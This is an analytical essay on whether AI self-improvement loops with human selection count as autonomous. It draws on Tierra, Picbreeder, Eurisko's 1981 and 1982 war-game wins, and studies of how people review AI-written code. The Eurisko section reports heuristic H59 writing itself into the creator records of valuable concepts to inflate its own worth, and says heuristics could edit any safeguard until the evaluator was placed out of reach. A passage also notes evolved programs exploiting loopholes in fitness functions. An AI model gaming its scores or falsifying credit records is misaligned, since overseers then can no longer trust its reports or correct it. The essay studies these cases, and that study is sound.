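This is now a common position in the philosophy of biology. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, reports wide agreement that it makes no sense to credit either genes or environment in a single case, though one may well be responsible for more of the variation in a population. In another paper, Northcott argues that analysis of variance measures the strength of causes poorly and proposes an alternative.

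Researchers can still ask what would have happened with a different selector or a different improver. If a second farmer starts with identical hens and the same barn but chooses parents that average only 105 eggs, her flock gains two eggs instead of four. The two-egg difference is due to the farmers' choice of parents. Researchers can make similar comparisons for AI systems, and these are more informative than a percentage.

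### Fitness from outside and from inside

Animals in the wild change without a breeder. Researchers in artificial life, who build evolving populations in software, have tried to reproduce both breeding and natural selection. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes the two usual methods. To imitate breeding, a researcher writes a fitness function, a formula that scores each program, and the scores determine which programs reproduce. The digital version of natural selection has no such formula and no target.

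The terms "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" make the distinction more precise. A process is extrinsic if the programmer builds it as a mechanism outside the evolving organisms, and intrinsic if the organisms and their surroundings carry it out themselves. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) applies the terms to three processes: how an organism develops from its genes, how its environment affects its survival and mating, and how it reproduces. The same system can be intrinsic in one process and extrinsic in another. According to the paper, all existing artificial systems hard-code at least some of these processes.

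#### Tierra

The best-known attempt at intrinsic fitness is Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Its organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves. Ray wrote the first one by hand, using 80 instructions, and put it into a block of memory with room for 60,000 (Ray 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*).

The program copied itself, its copies did the same, and the memory filled up. The system then began removing programs to make room. Occasional copying errors made some of the new programs different. No formula scored the programs, but those that reproduced quickly left more descendants, and over time the programs became faster.

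They also began to exploit one another. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014) describes short parasites that could reproduce only with the help of longer host programs. Hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to use the parasites for their own reproduction. Ray had written none of these strategies. He argued that artificial selection "can never be as creative as natural selection", because it doesn't let organisms invent their own ways of being fit.

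Yet Ray designed the world in which all this happened. Almost any random change breaks a program in ordinary machine code, so he invented a language of 32 instructions that could survive mutations. He also wrote the operating system, which stopped programs from overwriting their neighbors' memory. He told Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, that he had predefined only the "physics and chemistry" of the programs' universe. But that included a "reaper", which removed the oldest programs and those that made the most errors. In one set of experiments, under conditions that favored small programs, the self-copying programs shrank overnight from 80 instructions to as few as 22.

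The environment also limited what could evolve. Taylor notes that the language made parasites possible by letting a program find, read and run a neighbor's code, but it ruled out many other relationships. In every run, new variations eventually stopped making any difference to survival. Tierra is weak evidence for Ray's claim that natural selection is more creative, though he may be right.

*Learning and Complexity in Genetic Auto-Adaptive Systems*, which also uses Tierra, puts "natural" selection in quotation marks because the user specifies the environment. It suggests that "internal" and "external" selection would be more accurate terms.

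In AI, the distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic fitness is not the same as the one between programs and people. Nobody judged AIDE²'s rewrites during its run, but its fitness was still extrinsic because a scoring program outside the agents determined which one survived. So a loop that runs without people can still be a form of breeding. Tierra had intrinsic fitness, even though its designer shaped almost everything else.

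Whether selection is intrinsic or extrinsic also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* points out that selection by a breeder would be intrinsic if the breeder had evolved inside the system. Human farmers evolved on Earth, so pigeon breeding is extrinsic to the pigeons but intrinsic to life on Earth. Similarly, an engineer who approves changes to an agent is outside the agent but inside the laboratory.

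### Selecting without designing

Picbreeder, a website that the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley and his colleagues opened in 2007, is close to the opposite of Tierra because people did all the selecting. A visitor saw a page of small abstract images and picked the ones they liked. The program then made randomly altered versions of those images, and the visitor picked again. Visitors could publish an image, and others could continue breeding from it.

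Over time, they produced pictures that looked like butterflies, skulls and cars, often without aiming for them. Stanley once started from an image that resembled an alien's face. After several rounds, he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like the wheels of a car. He hadn't set out to make a car, and nobody trying to make one would have an obvious reason to start from a face.

Stanley and Brian Woolley later tried to reach such images on purpose. They used the same method for making variations but replaced the visitors with an automatic rule that favored whatever looked most like a finished Picbreeder image. This search often failed, especially with the more complex pictures, probably because the intermediate steps don't resemble the result. An early ancestor of the car looked like a face, and a rule that rewarded similarity to a car might have discarded it.

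This weakens the inference from human selection to human design. On the strict view, whoever applies the standard in each cycle decides the direction of the system's changes. Picbreeder's visitors chose the direction at every step without deciding where the steps would lead. A person who approves AI-written changes one at a time may be in the same position. Calling the final agent that person's design would credit them with a result they never had in mind.

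Nobody designed the car, including Picbreeder, although a person chose every one of its ancestors. Picbreeder's changes were random, and the program that made them was the same at the end as at the beginning, so it doesn't count as self-improving on the improver view either.

### Agents can see what the selector wants

An important difference between breeding and the AI pipelines is that hens can't find out that the farmer is counting eggs and then produce chicks that lay more. Darwin later compared a breeder to an architect who must build with uncut stones that have fallen from a cliff. The shape of each stone has natural causes, but those causes have nothing to do with the building.

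Language-model agents can design variations to suit a purpose. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves optimization software, which searches for the best solution to a mathematical problem. One agent edits the software, and another edits both agents' instructions. Before it proposes anything, the second agent can read the current code, all earlier changes, the records of past tests and their scores, and the agents' own notes on the problem. Unlike mutations, the proposals are therefore attempts to raise the score.

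The breeder's equation leaves this out, but an extra term can represent it:

```
R = h² × S + B
```

B is the average difference between parent and child that selection didn't cause. For hens it is close to zero. Suppose an improver is good enough at its task that its changes raise an agent's score by three points on average. With the earlier numbers, the response is then 4 + 3 = 7. If the selector chose at random, the four points from selection would disappear, but the three from the improver's changes would remain.

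Those three points can be credited to the improver because they don't depend on the selector. The improver and the selector jointly produced the four points from selection. In the earlier example, where the reviewer approved all 100 changes and all were good, S is zero and the whole gain is B, so the reviewer added nothing to it.

This difference mainly supports the view that only a changing improver matters. An improver whose B rises from three points to six has become better at improving, and researchers can measure that whether or not a person does the selecting. The difference also weakens the strict view, because the selector is no longer the only source of direction.

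The help is limited, because an improver with access to the criterion can still produce changes that don't meet it. The improvers in AIDE² and the DGM both worked from earlier test results, yet most of AIDE²'s proposed rewrites failed to beat the best version so far, and about half of the DGM's children on SWE-bench lost the ability to edit code. B may have been small or even negative in both systems, so much of the improvement still came from selection.

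A defender of the strict view could also use this point as support. If agents read the benchmark, the people who wrote it influence the proposals as well as the verdicts, which is more influence than a pigeon breeder has. This is true, but they have that influence before the run, and the narrower version of the strict view allows it as part of the endowment.

A system doesn't need to read the criterion to exploit its flaws, either. *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (2020) notes that simulated evolution often finds loopholes in badly written fitness functions, even though its variations are blind. An agent that can read the code may just find them sooner.

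### Nature has no standard of improvement

Zhang and colleagues compare the DGM to biological evolution, in which mutations appear without being checked first and natural selection then sorts them. The DGM follows the same order, but it is closer to breeding because it favors parents with high scores on a benchmark that people chose. Its rule of keeping every working agent also resembles a practice described in Darwin's chapter on breeding. Once a variety of plant is well established, seed-raisers stop selecting the best plants and only pull up the "rogues" that fall short of the standard.

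Nature has no equivalent of the benchmark. *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* says that no objective fitness function physically exists there. Whether an organism survives and reproduces depends partly on what other organisms do.

Tierra shows that a program can succeed under natural selection without being an improvement in the engineering sense. A parasite that can't copy itself without a host is worse than its ancestor by most engineering standards, yet it thrived in Tierra, at least while there were hosts to exploit. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* also points out that nothing in modern Darwinian theory implies a steady rise in complexity.

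Evolution produced human intelligence without a breeder, so undirected selection can produce very capable organisms. This does not show that an AI system could improve itself without people, because evolution had no aim that intelligence fulfilled, and calling the result an improvement applies a human standard afterward.

This supports the first premise of the strict view, that a change is an improvement only by some standard. It also counts against the most extreme form of that view, which would allow no human standard at all. Like Tierra, a loop without any standard might produce remarkable programs, but nobody could say it was improving, and its users would have no reason to expect anything useful.

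The view that autonomy comes in degrees gains the most, because it can treat the source of the standard as one choice among several. Avida, which other researchers based on Tierra, is a mixed case. Its programs copy themselves, as Tierra's do, but they reproduce faster if they solve problems the user sets. Taylor reports that in one study of how complex features evolve, the researchers offered nine rewards for increasingly complex tasks. The researchers supplied the drive toward complexity, but the programs still had to evolve ways of earning the rewards.

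## Eurisko and the credit for its tournament wins

In 1981 a program called Eurisko designed a fleet of imaginary spaceships that won a national war-game tournament. Douglas Lenat of Stanford University, who wrote the program, ran it at night and went through its results each morning to pick out those worth keeping. People have argued ever since about how much of the credit was his.

### From AM to Eurisko

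Eurisko grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which earned Lenat his doctorate in 1976. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections, and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting operation, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look for extreme examples, which led it to numbers with only two divisors, the primes.

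After about 200 discoveries, the share of AM's concepts that were any good began to fall, from 62.5% to less than 10%. It defined numbers that were both odd and even, for example. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets didn't suit the arithmetic that AM had reached. He wanted the next program to develop new heuristics itself.

This took him years, and the difficulty changed his mind about why AM had worked. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that AM defined each concept by a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp. The code for "set of sets", for example, checks that something is a set whose members are all sets. If AM replaced "set" with "list", it got a working definition of another sensible concept. Lisp is so close to mathematics that small edits to the code often produced good mathematics, and Lenat came to think AM's success looked "more like a fluke".

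Heuristics were harder to edit successfully. Some had conditions or actions more than a page long, and editing them nearly always produced something useless. Lenat gradually broke them into smaller pieces with standard purposes. As the average piece shrank from 60 lines to three, the same kinds of edits began to produce useful heuristics. He and John Seely Brown returned to the question in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. Their explanation matters for the dispute over credit because it attributes much of the programs' power to a notation that people had worked out beforehand.

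### Records, Worth and rules about rules

Eurisko stored everything it dealt with as a record with named slots. This is part of its record for the energy gun, a weapon in the war game:

| Slot | Contents |
|---|---|
| IsA | Defensive weapon, offensive weapon, physical object in the game |
| Worth | 100 (at first 500) |
| MyWorth | 400 (at first 500) |
| AttackInfo | The name of another record, with the gun's range and accuracy |
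| MyCreator | DLenat |
| MyTimeOfCreation | 4 June 1981, 16:19 |

The energy gun's Worth is a number from 0 to 1,000 that represents how useful the gun is on a ship. Dozens of simulated battles showed that a fleet could buy enough armor to make its ships immune to energy guns. Once nearly all the simulated fleets had this armor, ships with energy guns kept losing, and the gun's Worth fell from 500 to 100.

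MyWorth measures how useful the record has been to the program, and it can be high for a weapon that is useless in battle but a good source of ideas. Eurisko had spent time looking for analogies between the energy gun and other weapons, and little came of it, so this number fell too, but only to 400.

Heuristics were records as well, so one heuristic could edit another. In Lenat's example, a heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, and a second heuristic was to generalize anything that had often succeeded. H12 had several conditions joined by AND, and the program made a copy that joined them by OR. The copy passed its first test of relevance much more often than H12 did, but it was actually relevant no more often. The program deleted the copy and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. Two of them survived, including a rule against replacing AND with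 OR in a heuristic's conditions.

That is a lasting change to how Eurisko made later changes, which the improver view requires. But the gains from such changes were modest in some fields. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, the program considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, 11 of which were valuable heuristics. None was a powerful new heuristic for set theory or number theory. Lenat had also stored the main control loop as records so that Eurisko could rewrite it, but he reports that these rewrites always caused bugs.

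### The heuristic that took the credit

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached nearly the highest possible Worth. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what made it so good. When he monitored it, he found that after the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson describes it as writing itself into the MyCreator slots of the best new concepts.

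This was hard to prevent, because the heuristics could edit all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard. Lenat eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program couldn't change. Researchers today use the same solution when they keep the evaluator out of a system's reach.

Another faulty heuristic was to delete every heuristic the program had written. The program had written that one too, and it was among the first deleted, so the problem ended without intervention.

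### The 1981 fleet

Trillion Credit Squadron was a tournament version of the science-fiction game Traveller in which each player designed a fleet of up to 100 ships on a budget of a trillion credits. Each ship had about 50 features, such as armor, engines and fuel, and each feature typically had about ten possible values. That allows roughly 10⁵⁰ designs for a single ship. The battles needed little skill, so the better fleet usually won.

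Lenat entered 146 concepts from the rulebooks by hand. He also supplied a starting fleet of 20 large, fairly fast ships, each with one enormous gun. It looked like a good design, and the game's publishers had reached much the same one with their own computer model. Eurisko then repeated these steps:

1. It changed the number of ships, their size or their weapons, and discarded any fleet that broke the rules of the game.
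2. It simulated a battle between two fleets, which took between 2 and 30 minutes.
3. It compared the winner with the loser and wrote several general rules, any of which would have favored the winner.
4. It checked these rules against records of earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it designed fleets that followed one and broke the others, and made them fight.
5. It used the surviving rules to limit the changes it made next.

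The changes were random at first, but patterns soon emerged that favored more ships, smaller ships and heavier armor. The program also arrived at a very general rule that the best choice is usually close to the extreme but not at it.

Eurisko made some discoveries by accident. In one battle, a tiny unarmored ship survived round after round because nothing could hit it, and Eurisko adopted the design. It then searched for something that could destroy such a ship and found a slow, unarmored hulk with a single huge weapon that was easy to aim. Others exploited odd details of the rules. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 82 people became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

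*Note to Self* (2025), a wargamer's blog post, lists the fleet that went to the tournament:

| Class | Ships | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | Slow, heavily armored missile ships made from hollowed-out asteroids |
| Garter | 4 | Tenders for transporting other ships |
| Cisor | 4 | Larger asteroid ships, held in reserve |
| Queller | 3 | Hulks for destroying small, agile ships |
| Wasp | 7 | The "lifeboats" that were almost impossible to hit |
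| Bee | 3 | Very small fighters |

The tournament took place in San Mateo, California, over the July 4 weekend. In a typical battle, the enemy had about 20 large ships. In the first exchange of fire, Eurisko lost 15 of its 96 ships and the enemy lost five. Each enemy ship was therefore about 14 times as destructive as each of Eurisko's, but the enemy had lost a quarter of its fleet and Eurisko less than a sixth. After the second exchange, the enemy had 11 ships left and Eurisko had 70. After two more, the enemy had one and Eurisko had 46.

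Most opponents resigned once they saw the pattern. The last opponent had a similar fleet of heavily armored ships with few large weapons, but no lifeboats and nothing that could hit one. Lenat won this final by explaining how he could use the lifeboat, which Eurisko had found. If Eurisko were losing, he could leave a lifeboat at the front, withdraw and repair everything else, and start again, as often as necessary. His opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

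### The second win

The organizers changed the rules for 1982. They banned the repair of damaged ships, for example, which made the lifeboat almost useless. Part of the change was already scheduled, since the rulebook raised the permitted technology level each year. A contributor to *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, a discussion among Traveller players, notes that power, and so agility, was much cheaper at the new level.

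Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came out only a week or so before the tournament. In the first year, he said, a week wouldn't have been enough for the program to find a winning fleet, but many of its general heuristics still applied. The rule about nearly extreme choices quickly led to a ship with almost no defense, which filled an important role in the new fleet. Most of the other ships were fast and had no armor at all, the opposite of the year before. Lenat won again, and the last opponent again resigned without firing.

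According to Lenat, the organizers then said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he stayed away. In his paper, revised three months after the second win, he still looks forward to the 1983 contest. Presumably the organizers told him this after the revision, or he chose not to mention it.

### What Lenat did in the mornings

About every 12 hours of machine time, Lenat read through what Eurisko had produced. He removed heuristics he thought were wrong or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. If he began the simulations soon after creating the energy gun's record on 4 June, he had about 30 mornings to do this before the first tournament.

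The same date allows a rough check of Johnson's figure of some 10,000 battles. At two minutes each, the shortest time Lenat mentions, they would take 333 hours. One computer running 12 hours a night for thirty nights would provide 360 hours. The figure is possible only if the battles were very short or Lenat used several computers, and he did sometimes use more than one.

Lenat says that Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and recognized the importance of most of them. He recognized the importance of the rest, and he sometimes caught mistakes that it would have taken far too long to correct. He divides the credit for the win "about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO", but says the significant point is that "neither party could have won alone".

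Lenat gives no calculation for the 60%, and none could justify it if the two contributions depended on each other as he says. The second statement is more useful because someone could have tested it, though nobody did. Lenat reports no run in which he left the heuristics alone, and no attempt to design a fleet without the program.

### The dispute

Lenat never released Eurisko's code during his lifetime, so for decades nobody else could check what it did, and the story changed as people retold it. Most of the ships in its 1981 fleet were slow and weighed 11,100 tons, and the runner-up had envisioned something similar. But one magazine article, which the Traveller players quote, says that Eurisko won that year by outmaneuvering battleships with "agile little spacecraft no one else had envisioned". This may be a description of the fast fleet from 1982, which *Note to Self* couldn't find a copy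 of.

Even the careful accounts differ on some details. Lenat's paper mentions one lifeboat, while the published list has seven. He also calls Eurisko the top-ranked player in the United States, but *Note to Self* found that three national tournaments were held in 1981, with different winners and no play-off. Its author thinks Lenat's fleet would have beaten the other two winners' fleets, which were conventional. These discrepancies are a reason to distrust the legend, but they have no bearing on who designed the fleet.

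Some players object to the win itself. In *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, one argues that the fleet was illegal because it relied on drop tanks (disposable fuel tanks), and that incompetent referees allowed it. Another replies that drop tanks were legal until 1983. Lenat's paper supports this reply by listing their removal among the changes planned for 1983.

The first player also calls the work a "fairly trivial computing exercise", in which Lenat kept adjusting the program until it found a flaw in the game's rules. The other answers that if it had been trivial in 1981, somebody else would have done it. That answer isn't strong, because few players at the time would have had a research laboratory's computers and a month of nights to run them.

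A more serious doubt is whether Eurisko's heuristics were needed. The forum post *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suggests that the win reveals more about the game than about the program. If fleet design decides nearly every battle, any program that can simulate thousands of battles might find a winning fleet. One commenter compares this to computer versions of the board game Risk, which let people play so many games that they soon noticed the advantage of holding Australia. Another says that Lenat read the rules with the aim of winning, while most players came to role-play.

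Lenat thought neither a systematic search nor random sampling was likely to work, because there were too many possible fleets. But a search doesn't have to cover every fleet if small changes lead steadily toward better ones. A simple program could follow the early patterns he reports, which were more ships, smaller ships and more armor, by keeping whichever fleet won. Such a program might have had more trouble with the lifeboat, which turned up in an otherwise terrible fleet.

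The best evidence for the doubters is that the runner-up had a similar main fleet, apparently without using Eurisko, so another competitor could find the idea. Lenat still may not have been able to find it by himself. He says that nobody connected with the program had ever played the game or seen it played, and his own starting fleet was the conventional kind that lost.

The forum post proposed to settle the matter by trying to match Lenat's fleet with ordinary machine learning and genetic programming, an evolutionary method. If a standard method produced a similar fleet, Eurisko's ability to write its own heuristics would lose most of its importance in explaining the wins. Commenters offered advice and a copy of the 1981 fleet list, but nobody in the discussion reported a result. One commenter argued that giving Eurisko even 40% of the credit was probably too generous, because Lenat had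 a program to promote.

### The recovered code

Eurisko's source code turned up in November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, a programmer using the name White_Flame describes finding it. Lenat's thesis gave the names of AM's files and invited readers to copy them. White_Flame searched for those names and found Lenat's old directories in an archive of files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. The directories had been password-protected while Lenat was alive, and he had said in recent decades that he had kept no copies of the code.

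In 2024 another programmer got Eurisko running "with almost no changes" on Medley Interlisp, a modern version of the Lisp system Lenat wrote it for. The online repository for this version, *EURISKO* (seveno4), includes instructions for compiling and starting the program.

The surviving files show that Eurisko was a real program that other people can run, so anyone who suspected that Lenat had made it up was wrong. Researchers can now also read its heuristics and watch it write new ones, which should show how much it could do without him in the fields those files cover.

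It is still unclear whether those fields include the war game. White_Flame found files related to Traveller, but they were mixed in with others and needed more sorting, and the page's title lists Traveller with a question mark. The instructions for the working version don't mention the game. Repeating the 1981 experiment would require working copies of the 146 concepts, the battle simulator and the starting fleet, and the discovery of a few Traveller files doesn't establish that these survive.

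Even a complete copy of the program from July 1981 would not settle the question of credit. Its MyCreator slots would show which heuristics Lenat typed in and which the program wrote, but not which ones he deleted or how often he raised the Worth of one he liked. Another problem is that H59 falsified the kind of record a historian would want to count.

### How the four views apply

Eurisko doesn't count as self-improving on the view that human selection disqualifies a loop. Lenat judged its heuristics throughout the project, so it fails even the narrower rule that allows people to supply everything at the start. Schmidhuber's label for it, "human-assisted, non-autonomous", is fair. But the program ran each night without Lenat, and he expected it to correct some of its own mistakes eventually. A defender of this view should therefore argue that Lenat's participation disqualified the loop,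 not that the loop couldn't have run without him.

Eurisko has a much stronger claim to being recursive if the only requirement is that the improver changes. The rules it learned from battles became part of the improver and limited which fleets it tried next. There is suggestive evidence that they made it a better improver. When the 1982 tournament rules came out, Eurisko apparently needed about a week for a task that had taken longer the year before, though Lenat also had another year's experience by then. In another project, which simulated animal evolution, he reports almost no progress with random mutations and rapid progress once heuristics guided them, but he gives no figures. On this view, Eurisko was recursive in design, but it remains unclear how much the recursion helped.

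Lenat's paper gives some support to the view that people affect only how quickly a self-improving system reaches its results. Lenat says he caught mistakes that Eurisko would have corrected more slowly, which is a gain in speed. His claim that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone is compatible with this view, because the tournament had a fixed date. If Eurisko would have reached the same fleet by itself in September, Lenat's help changed only the timing, but without it they would have lost the tournament in July. However, Lenat also rewarded heuristics because he liked them, and he recognized good designs that the program had undervalued. Those choices could have changed which fleet it reached, so the view remains unproven in this case.

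The view that autonomy comes in degrees fits the case most easily, since it can list who did what:

| Choice | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Goal, game concepts and starting fleet | Lenat, before the run |
| Changes to the fleets | Eurisko |
| Winner of each simulated battle | Eurisko's simulator, under the game's rules |
| Which heuristics to keep | Eurisko at night, Lenat in the morning |
| Play at the tournament | Lenat |

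Nearly all of the disagreement is about the fourth row, and nobody can fill in its details. A log of every intervention would have helped a great deal if it listed each heuristic Lenat deleted or rewarded, its Worth before and after, and his reason. He would also have had to save a copy of the whole program each morning before he changed it.

With those copies, researchers could have applied the replacement test to each morning's changes and let the resulting fleets fight. A few runs of a simple search on the same simulator would have shown what the heuristics added. If the Traveller files turn out to be complete, someone could still start Eurisko with the original 20 ships, run it without any morning changes, and see whether it finds the asteroids.

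## Whether human approval filters AI-proposed changes

Lenat left no log of the heuristics he deleted or rewarded each morning, but software teams now routinely record their decisions on proposed changes. Engineers and AI agents submit each change as a pull request, a proposal that stays out of the shared code until someone merges it. The record shows who reviewed the change, what they wrote and whether it was merged. Researchers can use these records to study whether approval changes what gets built or only delays it.

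In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, issued a statement that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote this statement in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* and argue that approval means nothing if the person giving it doesn't understand the change.

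People can approve or refuse single changes, whole new versions or research questions. Refusing a single change removes one edit. Refusing a version can discard months of edits, and refusing a question means that nobody writes the edits it would have led to.

### Measuring a gate in bits

Information theory can measure how much a person's choice can contribute. Someone who picks one of eight equally likely candidates supplies log₂(8) = 3 bits, because it takes three yes-or-no answers to identify their pick. If they accept every candidate, they supply zero bits, because their decision is completely predictable.

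If a gate gives yes-or-no verdicts and approves a share p of the changes, the most it can supply is:

```
bits per verdict = -p log2(p) - (1 - p) log2(1 - p)
```

Each verdict from an approval gate supplies at most 1 bit of information if the gate approves half the changes, 0.47 bits if it approves 90% and 0.08 bits if it approves 99%. The automatic acceptance rule in AIDE² kept seven of 99 rewrites, so it supplied at most 0.37 bits per verdict, or about 36 bits over the whole run.

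In an imaginary laboratory, the numbers for a year might look like this:

| What people approve | Choices in a year | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Single changes | 50,000 yes-or-no verdicts | 50,000 |
| New versions | 12 yes-or-no verdicts | 12 |
| Research questions | 4 picks, each from a list of 64 | 24 |

Bits measure how many ways the choices could have gone, but not how much depended on them. For example, the four research questions supply only 24 bits, but they determine the purpose of all 50,000 changes.

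Bits also don't show whether the choices were any good. Suppose a water company has an agent that predicts demand. An improver proposes 100 changes to it, of which 80 would help and 20 would do harm. Four reviewers judge the same 100 changes:

| Reviewer | Harmful changes let through | Bits per verdict | Bits about whether a change is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 | 0 | 0 |
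| Rejects 20 at random | 16 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Rejects 15 harmful and 5 helpful changes | 5 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| Rejects exactly the 20 harmful changes | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The last three reviewers reject changes at the same rate, but one is guessing and another is never wrong. To tell them apart, the company has to find out what the rejected changes would have done, for instance by testing them in a copy of the system. It should also check whether the reviewer catches anything that the company's automatic tests miss.

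The reviewer who rejects at random would probably leave the company with a different agent, as the skeptical reviewer at the law firm would, but there is no reason to expect a better one. Approval can therefore affect the outcome without filtering out bad changes.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 802 developers at the company and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

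Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase. By the end, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. Because developers started using AI at different times, the researchers could compare changes in each developer's output with changes among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI accounts for a 1.46-fold increase, though the tools were not assigned at random.

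Review changed much more than the merge rate did:

| Share of pull requests | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 91% | 85% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

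As people reviewed less, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. If human reviewers had been stopping many bad changes that nothing else would catch, reverts should have become more common. This is some evidence that much of the human review wasn't filtering out bad changes, at least those with faults serious enough for someone to undo them. But in the same months automated reviewers took over much of the checking, the AI models improved, and human reviewers may have saved their attention for the riskiest changes. Any of these could have kept reverts flat even if human review had been a good filter.

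A flat rate can also hide a growing number of failures. If reverts make up 2% of pull requests before and after, a company with 3.1 times as many pull requests has 3.1 times as many reverts. People also can't undo a fault until somebody notices it, and they may be less likely to notice as they read less of the code. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but they can't rule out slower damage.

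The merge rate is even harder to interpret, because developers also abandon their own pull requests, and an automated review can lead them to do so. If every unmerged pull request were counted as a human refusal, human approval would have supplied up to 0.44 bits per verdict at the start and 0.61 at the end. It would then seem to filter more actively at a time when people were reviewing less.

One comparison suggests that human review delays AI-written changes without reshaping them much. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging, after allowing for the author, the month and the size of the change. They attracted about 9% more comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. The company decided which pull requests to label as AI-written, so these may have differed from the rest in other ways.

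In public projects, people often don't review AI-written changes. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub get no review, and that AI agents dominate the reviews of the rest. When people do take part, they are often giving instructions to an agent instead of judging its work, so counting reviews can greatly overstate how much people check. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that people and AI produced together also closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the existing code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members.

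### One engineer and a million lines

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in the programming language Zig. In May 2026 he had Anthropic's Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says he supervised the work alone and merged the result after 11 days. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, so this is a company's account of its own product.

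Over 11 days, Claude translated an average of about 48,700 lines of Zig a day, and the merged change added 1,009,272 lines, or about 91,800 a day. To keep up, Sumner would have needed to read more than three lines a second for eight hours a day. If a careful reader can manage 400 lines an hour, they would get through about 35,000 lines, or 3.5% of the total, in 11 eight-hour days, and would need about 315 days to read everything.

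Sumner therefore couldn't have approved the changes one by one, and he gave that job to AI. For each piece of code, one copy of Claude wrote the change and at least two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first full draft took about two days and that each change had two such reviews before it went in.

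Sumner worked mostly on the translation process. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, read the resulting guide, and tried the procedure on three files before running it on all 1,448. When something went wrong, he had Claude change the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. He also read a lot of the code side by side with the original. Before merging, he waited until the whole test suite passed and checked that no tests had been skipped.

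His final decision could supply at most one bit of information, but his instructions contained far more and affected thousands of changes. It was a real decision, since he had begun the project as a week-long trial and didn't expect it to work. But a single approval isn't enough to establish a rejection rate, so nobody can calculate how good a filter he was.

The translation introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team later fixed. In one case, the Zig code always ran a step inside a check, but released versions of the Rust code left out the whole check, including that step. The two passages looked almost the same, so a person who read every line could easily have missed the fault.

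Bun was also an unusually easy case for this kind of approval. It already had a test suite with about a million checks, and the old program showed what the new one should do. Most proposed improvements to an AI system have no finished original to compare against.

The case has a small connection to self-improvement because Claude did the work in Claude Code, a scaffold that runs on Bun. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June and now starts about 10% faster on Linux. Claude had rewritten part of the software its own scaffold runs on, and a person had approved the result without reading most of it.

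Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" to check whether people understand the work they are responsible for. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and question the people responsible, who must answer without AI help. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to stop releasing anything that depends on it. Sumner might do well in an audit of Bun's overall design, because the new code follows his own design. The standard in Anthropic's automation index is weaker, since people have to approve the output of work that Claude "leads" but don't have to understand it.

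Human approval can be useful even when the approver doesn't understand the change. A manager who can't read code is still a useful filter if they reject every version that fails an outside test. Understanding matters for faults the tests don't cover, where it may be the only thing a person can add.

### Choosing the question

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release systems. By mid-August, the research organization's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every workday of human labor. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

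People also help during the work. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An intervention could have rescued a task or only sped it up, so the figure doesn't show how many tasks would have failed without help. It also leaves out failed tasks, some of which people may have made worse. OpenAI measured all this itself, using an AI classifier. Bodkin and colleagues add that an intervention doesn't show that the researcher understands the work, because a researcher can keep asking for another attempt until something works.

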